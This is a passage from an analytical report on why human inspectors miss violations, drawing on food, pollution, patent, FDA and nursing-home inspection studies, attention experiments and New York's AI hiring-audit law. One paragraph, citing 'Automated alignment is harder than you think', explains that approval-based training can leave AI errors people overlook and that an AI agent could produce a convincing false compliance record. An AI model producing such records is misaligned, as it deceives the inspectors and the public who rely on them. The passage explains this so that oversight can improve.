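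Florida's results appear to differ from King County's, but the two may not conflict. Florida gave its restaurant inspectors a handheld device that reminded them of 1,000 possible violations, and Jin and Lee, in *Inspection Technology, Detection, and Compliance*, found that the inspectors detected 11% more violations as a result. In the simplest version of the King County analysis, the 95% confidence interval runs from about a 14% fall to a 14% rise in the odds of a citation, so the county's data are compatible with an effect as large as Florida's. The device may also have done more than remind inspectors of violations, since it replaced their previous way of working.

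The King County result probably understates what a first checklist for AI could do. The 15 violations involved old rules, and in 2017 the median member of the county's food program had been there for 15 years. A reminder adds little for people who already know the rule. An inspector who has never thought to request a hiring tool's complete decision data would learn something from a list that included that request. This supports using questionnaires like the one insurance examiners have started to use. The argument gets weaker as inspectors become familiar with the list, and it doesn't apply to failures that whoever wrote the list didn't think of.

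### Letting the regulator choose whom to inspect

The Indian experiment concerns discretion at an earlier stage, when a regulator decides which firms to visit. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which inspects industrial plants. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly selected group of plants and required the board to assign the extra visits at random. The other plants received only the visits that officials chose to make.

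Duflo and colleagues found that the extra inspections improved plants' compliance only slightly and made the board no more likely to identify extreme polluters. An agency that judged itself by visits and citations would have missed this, because plants in the selected group were more than twice as likely as the others to receive an inspection and a citation for breaking pollution standards.

The likely reason is that officials had already been visiting the worst plants. When they chose which plants to visit, they inspected half of them less than once a year, while those they expected to be dirtiest might receive ten visits. Random visits therefore went mostly to plants with less to find. Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from simulations of how the board and the plants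 behave, using a model fitted to the experimental data, so unlike the simple comparison of plants, it depends on the model's assumptions.

The result supports part of the case for the hunch, because officials had useful knowledge that a rule spreading visits evenly would have wasted. But the experiment tested how officials chose plants, not what inspectors noticed after arriving, so it offers no evidence that a veteran can sense an unfamiliar hazard. The board's knowledge was also limited. Duflo and colleagues found that the board had poor information on pollution and concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

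Regulators have even less information about AI. A pollution official can draw on a plant's industry, its age, earlier readings and the color of the river. Few inspectorates have a comparable record of which firms' AI systems have failed, and choosing which firms to visit based on a bad clue is no better than choosing at random. It may be worse if officials keep returning to the firms that talk most openly about their AI.

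Consider a regulator with 1,000 firms, 5% of which have a serious AI failure, and enough staff for 50 visits. If it chose firms at random, it would visit 2.5 failing firms on average. If good clues tripled that rate, as choosing plants tripled the reduction in pollution in Gujarat, it would visit 7.5. If it used clues to choose 40 firms and picked the other ten at random, it would visit 6.5. That is one fewer failing firm per round, but the random visits would let the regulator check whether its clues were any good and would sometimes reach firms nobody had suspected.

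Random visits can uncover only the problems that inspectors know how to detect. In Gujarat, a visit could reveal an unsuspected polluter because inspectors could measure emissions and compare them with a standard. If an inspector visits a firm with a biased hiring tool but doesn't know what to compute, the bias will go unnoticed.

### From known violations to unfamiliar AI failures

An agency could use King County's methods fairly directly for AI failures that it can already describe. It could send pairs of inspectors to judge the same AI scribe and find out which rules they interpret differently. They would probably disagree about "meaningful human oversight" as much as King County's inspectors did about raw eggs. The agency could then write guidance on those rules and test whether disagreement fell.

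One of Elias's training exercises shows how this might work. Washington's food rules allow kitchens to keep some food out of the refrigerator for up to four hours if they meet five conditions, including having written procedures. In one scenario, a school cafeteria has posted its procedures but fills the salad bar with canned beans that started at room temperature, and inspectors have to cite it. In another, the cook marks every container of meat with a discard time and appears to follow the rules, but the manager can't find the written procedures. If this is the first time inspectors have found the kitchen using the four-hour rule, they may pass it and check for the document next time.

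Inspectors of AI systems could learn to distinguish harmful problems from paperwork errors in the same way, using records from real visits. But they would still be practicing on failures that the scenario writers already understood.

To test whether any of this helps with unfamiliar failures, an agency would have to keep some faults out of the training. For example, it could train half its inspectors on AI scribes that record the wrong drug, then give all of them a scribe that drops the word "not" from some sentences. If the trained inspectors caught more of the new errors without raising more false alarms about accurate notes, they would have learned something more general than a list of violations.

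## What inspection records show about workload, experience and training

Few agencies run experiments, but nearly all keep inspection reports, and researchers have searched these for signs of what inspectors miss. Because a report lists only what the inspector cited, researchers compare visits where the premises were probably in similar condition but the inspector's circumstances differed. They might compare one inspector's visits over a day, or different inspectors' visits to the same site. If citations drop although the premises did not improve, the inspector probably missed or ignored something.

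The method relies on a simple relation:

citations = violations present × share detected and recorded

If about as many violations are present in the afternoon as in the morning, the ratio of afternoon to morning citations roughly equals the ratio of the two detection rates. A 3% drop in citations then means the inspector's detection rate fell by about 3% of its morning level, which could be a fall from 100% to 97% or from 10% to 9.7%. The comparison can therefore show that inspectors detect fewer violations when tired, but not how much they miss when fresh.

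### Late in the day

In a 2017 working paper, Ibanez and Toffel analyzed 12,017 food inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska, Camden County in New Jersey and Lake County in Illinois. Inspectors cited 3.15% fewer violations with each additional inspection in a day, and 5.07% fewer when a visit looked likely to run past their usual finishing time. Ibanez and Toffel compared different visits by the same inspector to the same establishment, so a lenient inspector or a dirty kitchen could not produce these results.

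The shortfall reaches about 9% by the fourth visit of the day (0.9685³ ≈ 0.91), or 14% if that visit is also at risk of running late. But only about one inspection in 11 was an inspector's fourth or later of the day, so the effect on the total is smaller.

In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, the published version, Ibanez and Toffel count hours instead of visits. They find that inspectors cite 3.73% fewer violations for each hour already spent inspecting that day, and 5.0% fewer when a visit might run late. Inspectors who risked finishing late found violations at about their usual pace but shortened the visit by about 4%. They cited 6.3% fewer noncritical violations, but there was no detectable drop in critical ones, which can more directly make people ill. Inspectors in a hurry seem to keep doing the checks they consider most important, and a new question about AI would probably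 not be among them.

The establishments that inspectors visited when they risked running late had averaged 3.1 violations at the previous inspection, against 2.3 for the others, so the pattern probably doesn't come from inspectors saving their cleanest kitchens for last. Ibanez and Toffel also assume that inspectors never cite violations that aren't there, and their interviews with inspectors supported this. If the assumption is wrong, some of the missing afternoon citations may be ones that even a fresher inspector should not have written.

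Each violation at one establishment also raised the number an inspector cited at the next by about 1.5%. If the first establishment had become clearly worse since its last inspection, citations at the next rose by 8%, but a clear improvement made no difference. The effect of a poor result faded over the next two or three visits. An inspector who has just found a faulty AI scribe might likewise look harder at the one in the next clinic, though the effect would probably be brief.

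All these effects are modest. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* estimates that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if an agency could eliminate the effects of long days and double the effect of a bad previous visit. No agency could arrange all of that, but it could easily schedule the hardest inspection first each morning.

### Half the time for the same application

The total time allowed for a case seems to matter more. Patent examiners are a close parallel to AI inspectors with a quota, because they have a fixed number of hours to judge technical claims made by people who usually know the subject better. At the US Patent and Trademark Office, the time allowed depends on the technical field and the examiner's pay grade, and each promotion cuts it by about 10 to 15%.

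In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman followed some 9,000 examiners through more than 1.1 million applications. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a field, so an examiner should get the same mix of applications after a promotion as before. The hours below are for applications in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, while the grant rates cover all fields.

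| Examiner's pay grade | Hours per AI application | Rise in the examiner's grant rate since GS-7 |
|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 3.8 points |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 7.7 points |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 11.5 points |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 14.8 points |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 16.8 points |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 18.6 points |

A rise of 18.6 points is large, given that examiners granted 68% of applications overall. Part of it may come from seniority, since the rise was only 10.3 points when Frakes and Wasserman allowed separately for years of service. But examiners who stayed in one grade for several years eventually began to grant fewer patents, perhaps because they were learning to write better rejections, and then granted more again after the next promotion. Experience alone can't easily explain this pattern.

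The last two promotions also free examiners from some of their supervisors' checks, which could make them more lenient. But grants also rose after the earlier promotions, which did not change the formal checks.

To check whether the extra patents were good, Frakes and Wasserman took 172,103 US patents whose inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application. Patents that an examiner granted at GS-14 were 7 percentage points less likely to have succeeded in both places than those the same examiner granted at GS-7. This shows that the extra patents were weaker than average, but not that they were invalid, because the foreign offices also make mistakes.

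Patent examiners who were short of time did less of the slowest work. To reject a claim as obvious, an examiner usually has to piece together several earlier documents, and the share of rejections on this ground was 5 percentage points lower at GS-14, where examiners have less time, than at GS-7. Testing thousands of loan decisions for bias is similarly slow. Examiners must also grant a patent if they can't state a reason to refuse it. An inspector who runs out of time before finding evidence against an AI system is in much the same position, because the firm passes unless the inspector records a failure.

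The parallel suggests that if an agency adds AI to its inspectors' duties without adding hours, they will pass more of what they inspect. It doesn't show how many hours would be enough. Even at GS-7, with 45 hours for an AI application, examiners may have been missing problems.

### Courses and recent practice

Ideally, inspection records would also show whether training works. *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, an early draft by Macher, Mayo and Nickerson, analyzed 14,162 FDA inspections of 3,753 drug plants by 783 investigators from 1990 to 2003. They estimated how an investigator's courses and experience changed the chance of the most serious outcome, a recommendation for official action such as a recall or a warning letter. The estimates allowed for differences in products, plants and FDA districts.

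Investigators who had taken a course on industrial sterilization were about 26 percentage points more likely to recommend action, while those who had taken one on the manufacture of active ingredients were 33 points less likely. A course on inspections before drug approval lowered the chance by 22 points, although the evidence for that drop is weaker. These numbers are suspiciously large, since a 33-point drop is possible only if investigators without the course recommended action at least a third of the time.

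The two courses associated with fewer citations may still have improved inspections. An investigator who understands how a plant makes its ingredients may recognize that an odd-looking process is safe, where a less informed colleague would have recommended action, so fewer citations could mean fewer false alarms. FDA may also have sent people with different training to different kinds of problem, which could explain the differences among all three courses. A good course on AI could also lower the number of findings, if inspectors learned which strange outputs were harmless, and would then look like a waste of money in the agency's statistics.

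Recent experience had a clearer effect. An investigator with ten inspections in the previous 12 months was 20 points more likely to recommend action than one with five, and one with 15 was 24 points more likely. Inspections from the year before that brought no such increase. Macher and colleagues think investigators forget. The pattern could also arise if FDA gives its busiest investigators the worst plants, although it held up when the researchers compared inspections within the most frequently inspected plants.

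If skill fades this quickly, a two-day AI course will do little for an inspector who handles a serious AI case every other year. Assigning AI cases to fewer inspectors would give each of them more practice but leave most inspectors with none.

Investigators also recommended action more often at American plants than at foreign ones. Macher and colleagues suspect that American investigators were at a greater disadvantage abroad, where the gap between their knowledge and the plant managers' was wider, though the foreign plants may have been better run. A general inspector in a data science department might be at a similar disadvantage.

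In the published version, *Regulator Heterogeneity and Endogenous Efforts to Close the Information Asymmetry Gap*, Macher, Mayo and Nickerson (2011) again found considerable differences between investigators, which depended partly on their training and experience. The general finding is safer to rely on than the draft's exact percentages.

### When the inspector comes back

Experience at a particular site can have the opposite effect. In Ibanez and Toffel's data, inspectors who returned to an establishment cited about 11% fewer violations than on their first visit, even though they stayed about 8% longer. The comparison adjusts for the fact that establishments tend to improve between inspections. Jin and Lee found a similar gap in Florida restaurants, where inspectors new to a restaurant reported roughly 13 to 18% more violations than inspectors on their second visit. Part of the Florida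 gap arose because some inspectors were stricter than others.

Fewer citations on a return visit could reflect a real improvement, if the owner fixed what the inspector pointed out last time. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) avoids this ambiguity by using product recalls as the outcome. It tests whether the results of seven years of FDA inspections of medical-device plants predicted later recalls. As Ball explained in CTEmag's *UI study*, recalls are harder to manipulate than violation counts.

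The data covered 4,767 inspections, including 1,570 repeat visits by the same investigator. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017) reports that inspection results predicted recalls well on an investigator's first visit to a plant but much less reliably on later visits, when the plant's recall risk rose regardless of the result. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* puts the increase in the recall hazard, the rate at which recalls occur, at 21% for a second inspection by the same investigator and 57% after a third.

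The 57% figure is based on only 285 visits, since investigators rarely inspected the same plant three times. Siemsen suggests that plants relax their standards as they become familiar with an investigator, which is a different problem from the investigator no longer noticing things. FDA might also have sent investigators back to plants it was already worried about. The loss of predictive power is a bad sign under any of these explanations, because inspection results are supposed to show FDA which plants to worry about.

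Ball and colleagues recommend rotating inspectors as a remedy, but rotation has a drawback for AI. An inspector who saw a hospital's triage tool last year can ask what the vendor has changed since then, while a newcomer may spend the whole visit working out what the tool does. An agency could get both familiarity with the tool and a fresh view of it by sending one returning inspector and one new one.

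### A clean record or a lenient inspector

Individual inspectors in these studies can differ widely. In the draft by Macher and colleagues, the strictest FDA investigator was 44 percentage points more likely than the average one to recommend action, after allowing for the type of plant. They note that the economist Jonathan Feinstein had earlier found significant differences among inspectors of US nuclear power plants and among OSHA inspectors. The nuclear inspectors differed even though they are highly specialized and work with detailed rules, so an agency can't assume that technical expertise will make its staff agree.

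This matters for anyone who reads a low citation rate as a sign of safety. Suppose two nuclear plants each have a violation on 40% of visits. One has an inspector who catches 90% of violations, and the other has an inspector who catches 30%:

0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

The second plant looks three times as safe as the first, although they are equally bad. A third plant with a violation on only 12% of visits, and an inspector who catches every one, would have the same record as the second. The agency can tell these plants apart only if inspectors sometimes swap plants, which would show whether the low numbers are due to the plant or the inspector.

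Paired inspections show disagreement between inspectors more directly than records do. In King County, 60% of pairs differed on at least one major violation. But records cover years of ordinary work, when nobody was watching the inspectors. An agency that uses its records to choose which firms to visit should first correct them for how strict each inspector is. Otherwise it will keep passing over firms that happened to get a lenient inspector.

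### Checking the inspectors' work

Inspection records from US nursing homes come closer to a direct count of misses. State surveyors inspect the homes on behalf of the federal government, and federal surveyors then re-inspect a small sample, usually within two months. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed these re-inspections for fiscal years 2002 to 2007. In about 15% of them, state surveyors had failed to cite at least one problem of the most serious kind, where residents had been harmed or were in immediate danger. In about 70%, they had failed to cite at least one less serious problem that could still have caused more than minimal harm.

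These percentages are shares of inspections in which state surveyors missed at least one problem, so they don't mean that surveyors overlooked 15% of all serious problems. The true shares could be higher, because the federal team can also overlook problems. Still, trained surveyors failed to record harm to residents, which they had specifically come to look for. Inspectors are unlikely to do better with AI failures that nobody has described to them.

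An agency could copy this method for AI by sending a data scientist, rather than another general inspector, to a random sample of firms that its inspectors had recently passed.

### Failures that leave no record

Most of these studies rely on citations, so inspection records are least informative about AI failures that inspectors were never trained to see. If inspectors never recognize that a hiring tool is biased, they will not cite it at any time of day, and a study of their schedules will find that tiredness makes no difference. Studies of training and rotation will find no effect for the same reason.

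Some harms go unrecorded because they break no rule. *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection* (Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which Wisconsin's environmental regulator used a computer vision model to find farms spreading manure in winter, when it easily washes into rivers and lakes. The model searched satellite images, and the regulator's specialists then visited sites or contacted farmers. Of the spreading that the regulator confirmed, 82% was not covered by the rules, often because the farm was just too small or had spread the manure just before the ban began on 1 February.

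The regulator was less enthusiastic about the tool than an environmental group that tested it at the same time, because the regulator wanted clear violations and the group wanted to know where the manure was. A researcher who had only the regulator's list of violations would have seen less than a fifth of the problem. Enforcement records may similarly miss much of the harm from AI. An inspector who notices that a chatbot gives terrible advice may have nowhere to record it if the advice isn't illegal.

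Agencies could learn more by working backwards from AI failures that came to light in some other way, such as a lawsuit, a recall or a leak. For each failure, the agency would check whether an inspector had visited while the system was failing and, if so, what the inspector wrote. If inspectors had visited 25 of these firms during the failure and mentioned the problem at two, the detection rate for such failures would be 8%, with a wide margin of error. The rate for AI failures in general would probably be lower, since failures that eventually came to light were presumably easier to notice than those that never did.

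## Laboratory experiments on noticing the unexpected

Unlike readers of inspection reports, psychologists who study misses know exactly how many targets people overlooked, because they placed the targets themselves. Their experiments cover two problems that an AI inspector is likely to have. People overlook plainly visible things they aren't looking for, and they also miss targets that very rarely appear, even when looking for them. Most of these experiments use pictures on a screen, so they bear mainly on the noticing step of the detection chain. Experiments on people who check AI output are closer to an inspector's work, but there are fewer of them.

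### The gorilla in the lung scan

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something unexpected but fully visible while concentrating on something else. In the classic demonstration, people watch a video and count how often a team passes a ball. About half of them don't see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game.

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) tried this on experts. According to *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024), 24 radiologists searched five sets of CT scans for lung nodules, which are abnormal growths. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. All 25 participants without medical training also missed it.

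*The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) used a real tumor, because radiologists don't need to find gorillas and the earlier result might not apply to failures that matter professionally. Fifty radiologists, half of them still in training, marked the lung nodules in a series of chest scans. The last scan also contained a breast mass 9.1 cm across, about 30 times the size of the smallest nodules. When asked directly on a computer afterwards whether that scan showed signs of breast cancer, 33 of the 50 answered no. Those who missed the mass had about as many years of experience as those who saw it and were about as good at finding nodules.

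Williams and colleagues then gave 30 other radiologists the same scan with a checklist of possible abnormalities that included a breast mass, and only one of them missed the mass.

This is better evidence for checklists than King County's score sheet was. But King County's inspectors already knew to look for the violations on the sheet, whereas the first group of radiologists had been told to look for something else. An inspector told to check an AI system's documents is in the same position as those radiologists. If the inspection form also required comparing ten AI-written notes with the recordings they were based on, the inspector would probably find errors they would otherwise have missed.

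Experience helps in some of these studies. In a simulated traffic stop that Hults and colleagues describe, 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the car's dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. Of these experiments, this one is perhaps the closest to a frontline official's work. But police officers have reason to worry about guns at every stop, so experience may have made the gun less unexpected. When researchers hid a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray and showed it to 699 anesthesiologists and residents, only 34 reported it, and the long-serving ones did no better than the others.

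Hults and colleagues suspect that training can teach people to expect particular things without making them better at noticing what they still don't expect. Agencies probably can't solve the problem by hiring for cognitive ability either. Measures of that ability predict how well people do on many attention tasks, but a meta-analysis of 38 articles found little sign that they predict who notices an unexpected object.

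Hults and colleagues are also strict about what counts as failing to notice the unexpected. Radiologists know that incidental findings are part of their job, so one who misses a tumor may have been looking for tumors half-heartedly, which is a different failing. The difference matters to an agency choosing a remedy, because better concentration might help an inspector who is half looking for a fault but would do little for one who has no idea that it could exist.

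People are less likely to notice something unexpected when their task is demanding. In one of the surgical studies in the review, surgeons and surgical residents watched a video of an operation with a stray swab at the edge of the picture. Sixteen of the 34 who only watched noticed the swab, compared with three of the 39 who also had to count the movements of two instruments. Adding 20 AI questions to an inspection form may therefore help inspectors detect the problems those questions cover but make them less likely to notice others.

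### When failures are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search displays somewhat like airport baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the displays did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and his colleagues thought that people give up on each new display sooner after a long run of finding nothing.

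In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many of these people had seen the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. They asked 20 young adults to search 1,400 displays of everyday objects for a tool, and gave half the participants a key for correcting their previous answer.

| Displays containing a tool | Missed, no correction key | Missed, with correction key | False alarms, no correction key |
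|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% | 0.70% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% | 0.22% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% | 0.06% |

With the key, people missed only 10% of the rare tools. Without it they missed 31%, even though the experimenters had warned them to resist the habit of answering "absent".

The false alarms help to explain what rarity did. A standard measure of how well people can tell a target from everything else is sensitivity, written d′:

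d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For the people without the key, this gives

tools in 50% of displays: z(0.90) − z(0.0070) ≈ 1.28 + 2.46 = 3.74

tools in 2% of displays: z(0.69) − z(0.0006) ≈ 0.50 + 3.24 = 3.74

The match is partly luck, since each false-alarm rate comes from six or seven mistaken key presses. Still, it suggests that people could tell a hammer from a toy about as well as before but had become much more reluctant to report a hammer. An inspector who has passed 99 AI systems in a row may similarly want stronger evidence before flagging the hundredth.

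It is less clear how far this applies to slower work. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers took under three seconds per display, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. A laboratory study of radiologists found no significant effect of prevalence. But in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe discusses a test with real breast-cancer screening and suggests that rarity may account for about half of the cancers radiologists miss.

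The rarity of each kind of target also seems to matter. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a screening game in which players looked for 78 kinds of prohibited item. They spotted 92% of the items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time. This suggests that inspectors may miss rare kinds of AI failure even if AI failures as a whole are common. For example, an inspector might find a missing hazard log every week but encounter an AI scribe that drops the word "not" only once in a career.

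Researchers have tried many remedies for the tendency to miss rare targets, mostly without success. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that failed, including making people wait before answering, filming them, and showing them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of these misses to wandering attention, which might explain why making people wait doesn't help.

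One remedy did eliminate the effect. The experimenters asked which item looked most like a target instead of asking whether a target was present. An airport couldn't use this method because it would flag an item in every bag. When other researchers added a second question asking whether the flagged item was really a target, the misses came back.

Inspectors may be able to use it, though. They visit only a few firms a week, so an agency could feasibly have them pick out the most worrying AI output at each firm and follow it up. Given the results on the second question, the inspector should probably send that output to someone else instead of deciding alone whether it is a failure.

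### Practice on known targets

Becker and colleagues had more success with "probes", which are extra displays that always contain a target and show people afterwards where it was. In their first experiment, students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers scattered 50 probes among the ordinary displays, students found more of the Ts in those displays without raising more false alarms.

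The second experiment tested whether the benefit spread to other targets. The researchers had 160 students look for either a T or an O, and varied how many of the 50 probes contained each letter. When every probe contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. They got slightly worse at finding the other letter, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

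A third experiment, which tracked the eye movements of 32 students, suggested why. Probes raised the share of targets found from 68% to 76%, but students did not look at more items before giving up. Instead, they looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the probes.

Letters on a screen are very different from AI systems, but this experiment is close to the held-out test that an agency could run on its inspectors with AI scribes. The result is discouraging because, if inspectors respond like these students, a course built around scribes that record the wrong drug will lead them to check the drug names first but make them no more likely to notice a missing "not".

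What counts as a new kind of target is somewhat flexible. In an earlier experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, practice helped people find guns and knives even though the pictures of weapons used in practice differed from those used as real targets. Practice on several wrong drugs might therefore help with a drug that the course never mentioned. A little practice also helped in Becker's experiment, where a letter that appeared in only ten of the 50 probes still became slightly easier to find. This is a reason to give inspectors a few examples of many AI failures rather than many examples of one.

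Airport screening systems already project pictures of fictitious weapons into images of real luggage and tell the screener afterwards. In the same way, an inspectorate could slip AI-written notes with known faults into the files its inspectors review and measure what share they catch. Hardly any agency has this figure, though it would cover only faults that somebody at the agency had thought of.

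The agency would also have to count false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missing rare targets. The only one that worked was bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback, and it also increased false alarms. Becker's probes did not increase them, so the evidence conflicts.

A small rise in false alarms matters a great deal when failures are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 AI systems are failing. Before a course, inspectors catch seven of them and wrongly flag 2% of the 990 sound systems, or about 20, so 26% of their flags are right. After the course, they catch nine but wrongly flag 6% of the sound systems, or about 59, so only 13% of their flags are right. They now find two more failures but wrongly flag 39 more sound systems. That may be worthwhile if each flag leads to a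 phone call, but very harmful if each leads to a suspended product. If the course provider reports only that detection rose from 70% to 90%, the agency can't weigh that gain against the added false alarms.

### Catching errors in AI output

Inspectors will increasingly use AI themselves, for example to choose files or summarize a vendor's documents. This exposes them to automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. People with this bias overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they follow its advice when it is wrong. The report finds evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but says its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

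Experiments on public-sector decisions have not always found a bias toward following algorithms. In one, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Participants who were told the prediction came from an algorithm were no more inclined to follow it than those who were told it came from a human expert, and a second experiment gave the same result. In the second experiment, however, participants were more inclined to follow advice that predicted poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person.

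*‘Just like I thought’* reports a related result for Dutch police officers using a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these agreed with their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not change their trust.

So officials don't obey algorithms blindly, and an inspector might still act on a hunch that the software contradicts. But the police officers went along with the algorithm when it agreed with what they already thought. Most inspectors expect most firms to comply, so they may accept an AI summary of a vendor's file that reports everything is in order.

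In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States. Most knew that AI makes mistakes, and many reported checking for them, for instance by comparing answers with other websites. The survey can't show whether these checks catch any mistakes.

Experiments on what people do are less encouraging. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review them in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a paper on chatbots that give plausible but wrong answers on behalf of a company, hospital or public body. In one experiment, medical students who saw the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice about as often as students who saw no warning. Another tested members of the public on ten medical scenarios. Participants helped by a leading AI model were no better at identifying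 the condition than those using their usual methods, and they did worse than the model alone. Even a good model can lead to bad decisions when a person has to ask it questions and interpret its answers, so an inspector who sees only the vendor's test scores may wrongly conclude that people will make good decisions with it.

In one of these experiments, explanations led people to rely more on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, while links to sources led them to rely less on the wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues think that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to check. If that holds for inspectors, a vendor's fluent explanation could leave them more confident but no better informed, and they would do better to ask for the underlying record.

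AI errors may also be harder to spot than human ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that developers train models partly on human approval, which rewards output that looks right to human judges, so the remaining errors tend to be ones people overlook. The paper is about AI-generated research and offers this as an argument, not an experimental result, but the same reasoning would apply to compliance documents. Inspectors have learned to distrust forms with gaps, contradictions and copied dates, and an AI agent can produce a false record with none of these.

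### Telling people where a system fails

The most promising experiment in Blanchard's review resembled training people to catch AI errors. Cabrera and colleagues gave participants short descriptions of where an AI system tended to go wrong and tested them on tasks in three domains. With the descriptions, participants were better at catching the system's errors and at judging when to rely on it.

That fits the radiology results. In another study that Hults and colleagues describe, neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 of 60 patients. Two who were told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55 or 56 of the 60. People benefit greatly from being told where to look but very little from being told that mistakes are possible.

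For an agency, this makes a vendor's list of known failures more useful than a general course on the risks of AI. But Cabrera's descriptions covered patterns that the researchers had already found. Participants did better on the errors described, but it is unclear whether they would also have become better at catching other kinds of error. It is also not known whether people check some subjects more carefully than others, such as drug doses more than appointment times. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared how carefully people check different subjects.

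An agency thinking of buying a course can ask the provider whether the final test included any kind of error the lessons left out. If it didn't, a high score shows only that people learned the lessons.

### Seconds in the laboratory, weeks in an investigation

Unlike laboratory volunteers, investigators can return to a firm, request more records and ask a colleague. Fleck and Mitroff's correction key suggests that the chance to go back is valuable, and agencies could easily provide it by letting inspectors reopen a report without having to justify the first version. But the key worked because people had already half noticed the tool, and an inspector who saw nothing odd would have no reason to reopen a report.

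More time doesn't reliably help either. The radiologists who missed the breast mass could scroll through the scan for as long as they liked. Williams and colleagues found no clear difference between them and the radiologists who noticed it in how long they took or how much of the image they covered. Hults and colleagues mention a patient who carried a 15 cm piece of catheter for 12 years. Several X-rays and CT scans during that time could have revealed it, but each new reader was presumably looking for something else.

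If regulators request a hiring tool's records, a computer can calculate its impact ratio, so nobody has to spot the bias by reading files. The laboratory findings matter little in such cases, provided that someone thinks to run the calculation. They matter most for failures that a person has to catch by reading, such as errors in medical notes or bad advice from a chatbot.

Becker and colleagues report that experiments have produced mixed results on whether it helps to have two people search for the same rare target. Hults and colleagues recommend a second reviewer with different expectations or a different task, so that the object the first reviewer overlooked would be relevant to the second. An agency could have one inspector read the vendor's documents while another, who has not seen them, talks to patients or rejected applicants. The inspectors would learn from a complaint what to look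 for, as the second group of radiologists did from the list of abnormalities.

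## How agencies have fared when they inspected AI

New York City is one of the few places where an agency has inspected AI for long enough that others could check its record. In July 2023 the city became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. State auditors later reviewed the same companies and counted what city staff had missed. Insurance regulators in a dozen states have since tried a questionnaire instead, which has a much shorter record.

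### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates for a job or a promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers who use such a tool must have an independent auditor calculate its impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity every year, post a summary of the results on their website, and tell New York candidates that they use the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and can seek up to $1,500 per violation per day.

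Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied, so a DCWP official who noticed the figure would have no breach to record. Other discrimination laws might apply, but other agencies enforce them. In effect, DCWP staff check whether employers have disclosed their results, which is much easier than finding out whether a tool is biased.

Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. Two firms could therefore buy identical software and only one would need an audit. An inspector couldn't tell which one from the firms' websites and would have to learn how their recruiters use the output.

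### One problem or seventeen

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the auditors interviewed officials, read DCWP's procedures, made test calls to the city's 311 line and re-examined DCWP's review of 32 companies. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits, and DLA Piper, which also described the audit, is a law firm that advises employers. Both firms gain if employers worry about enforcement, but their accounts of the findings agree.

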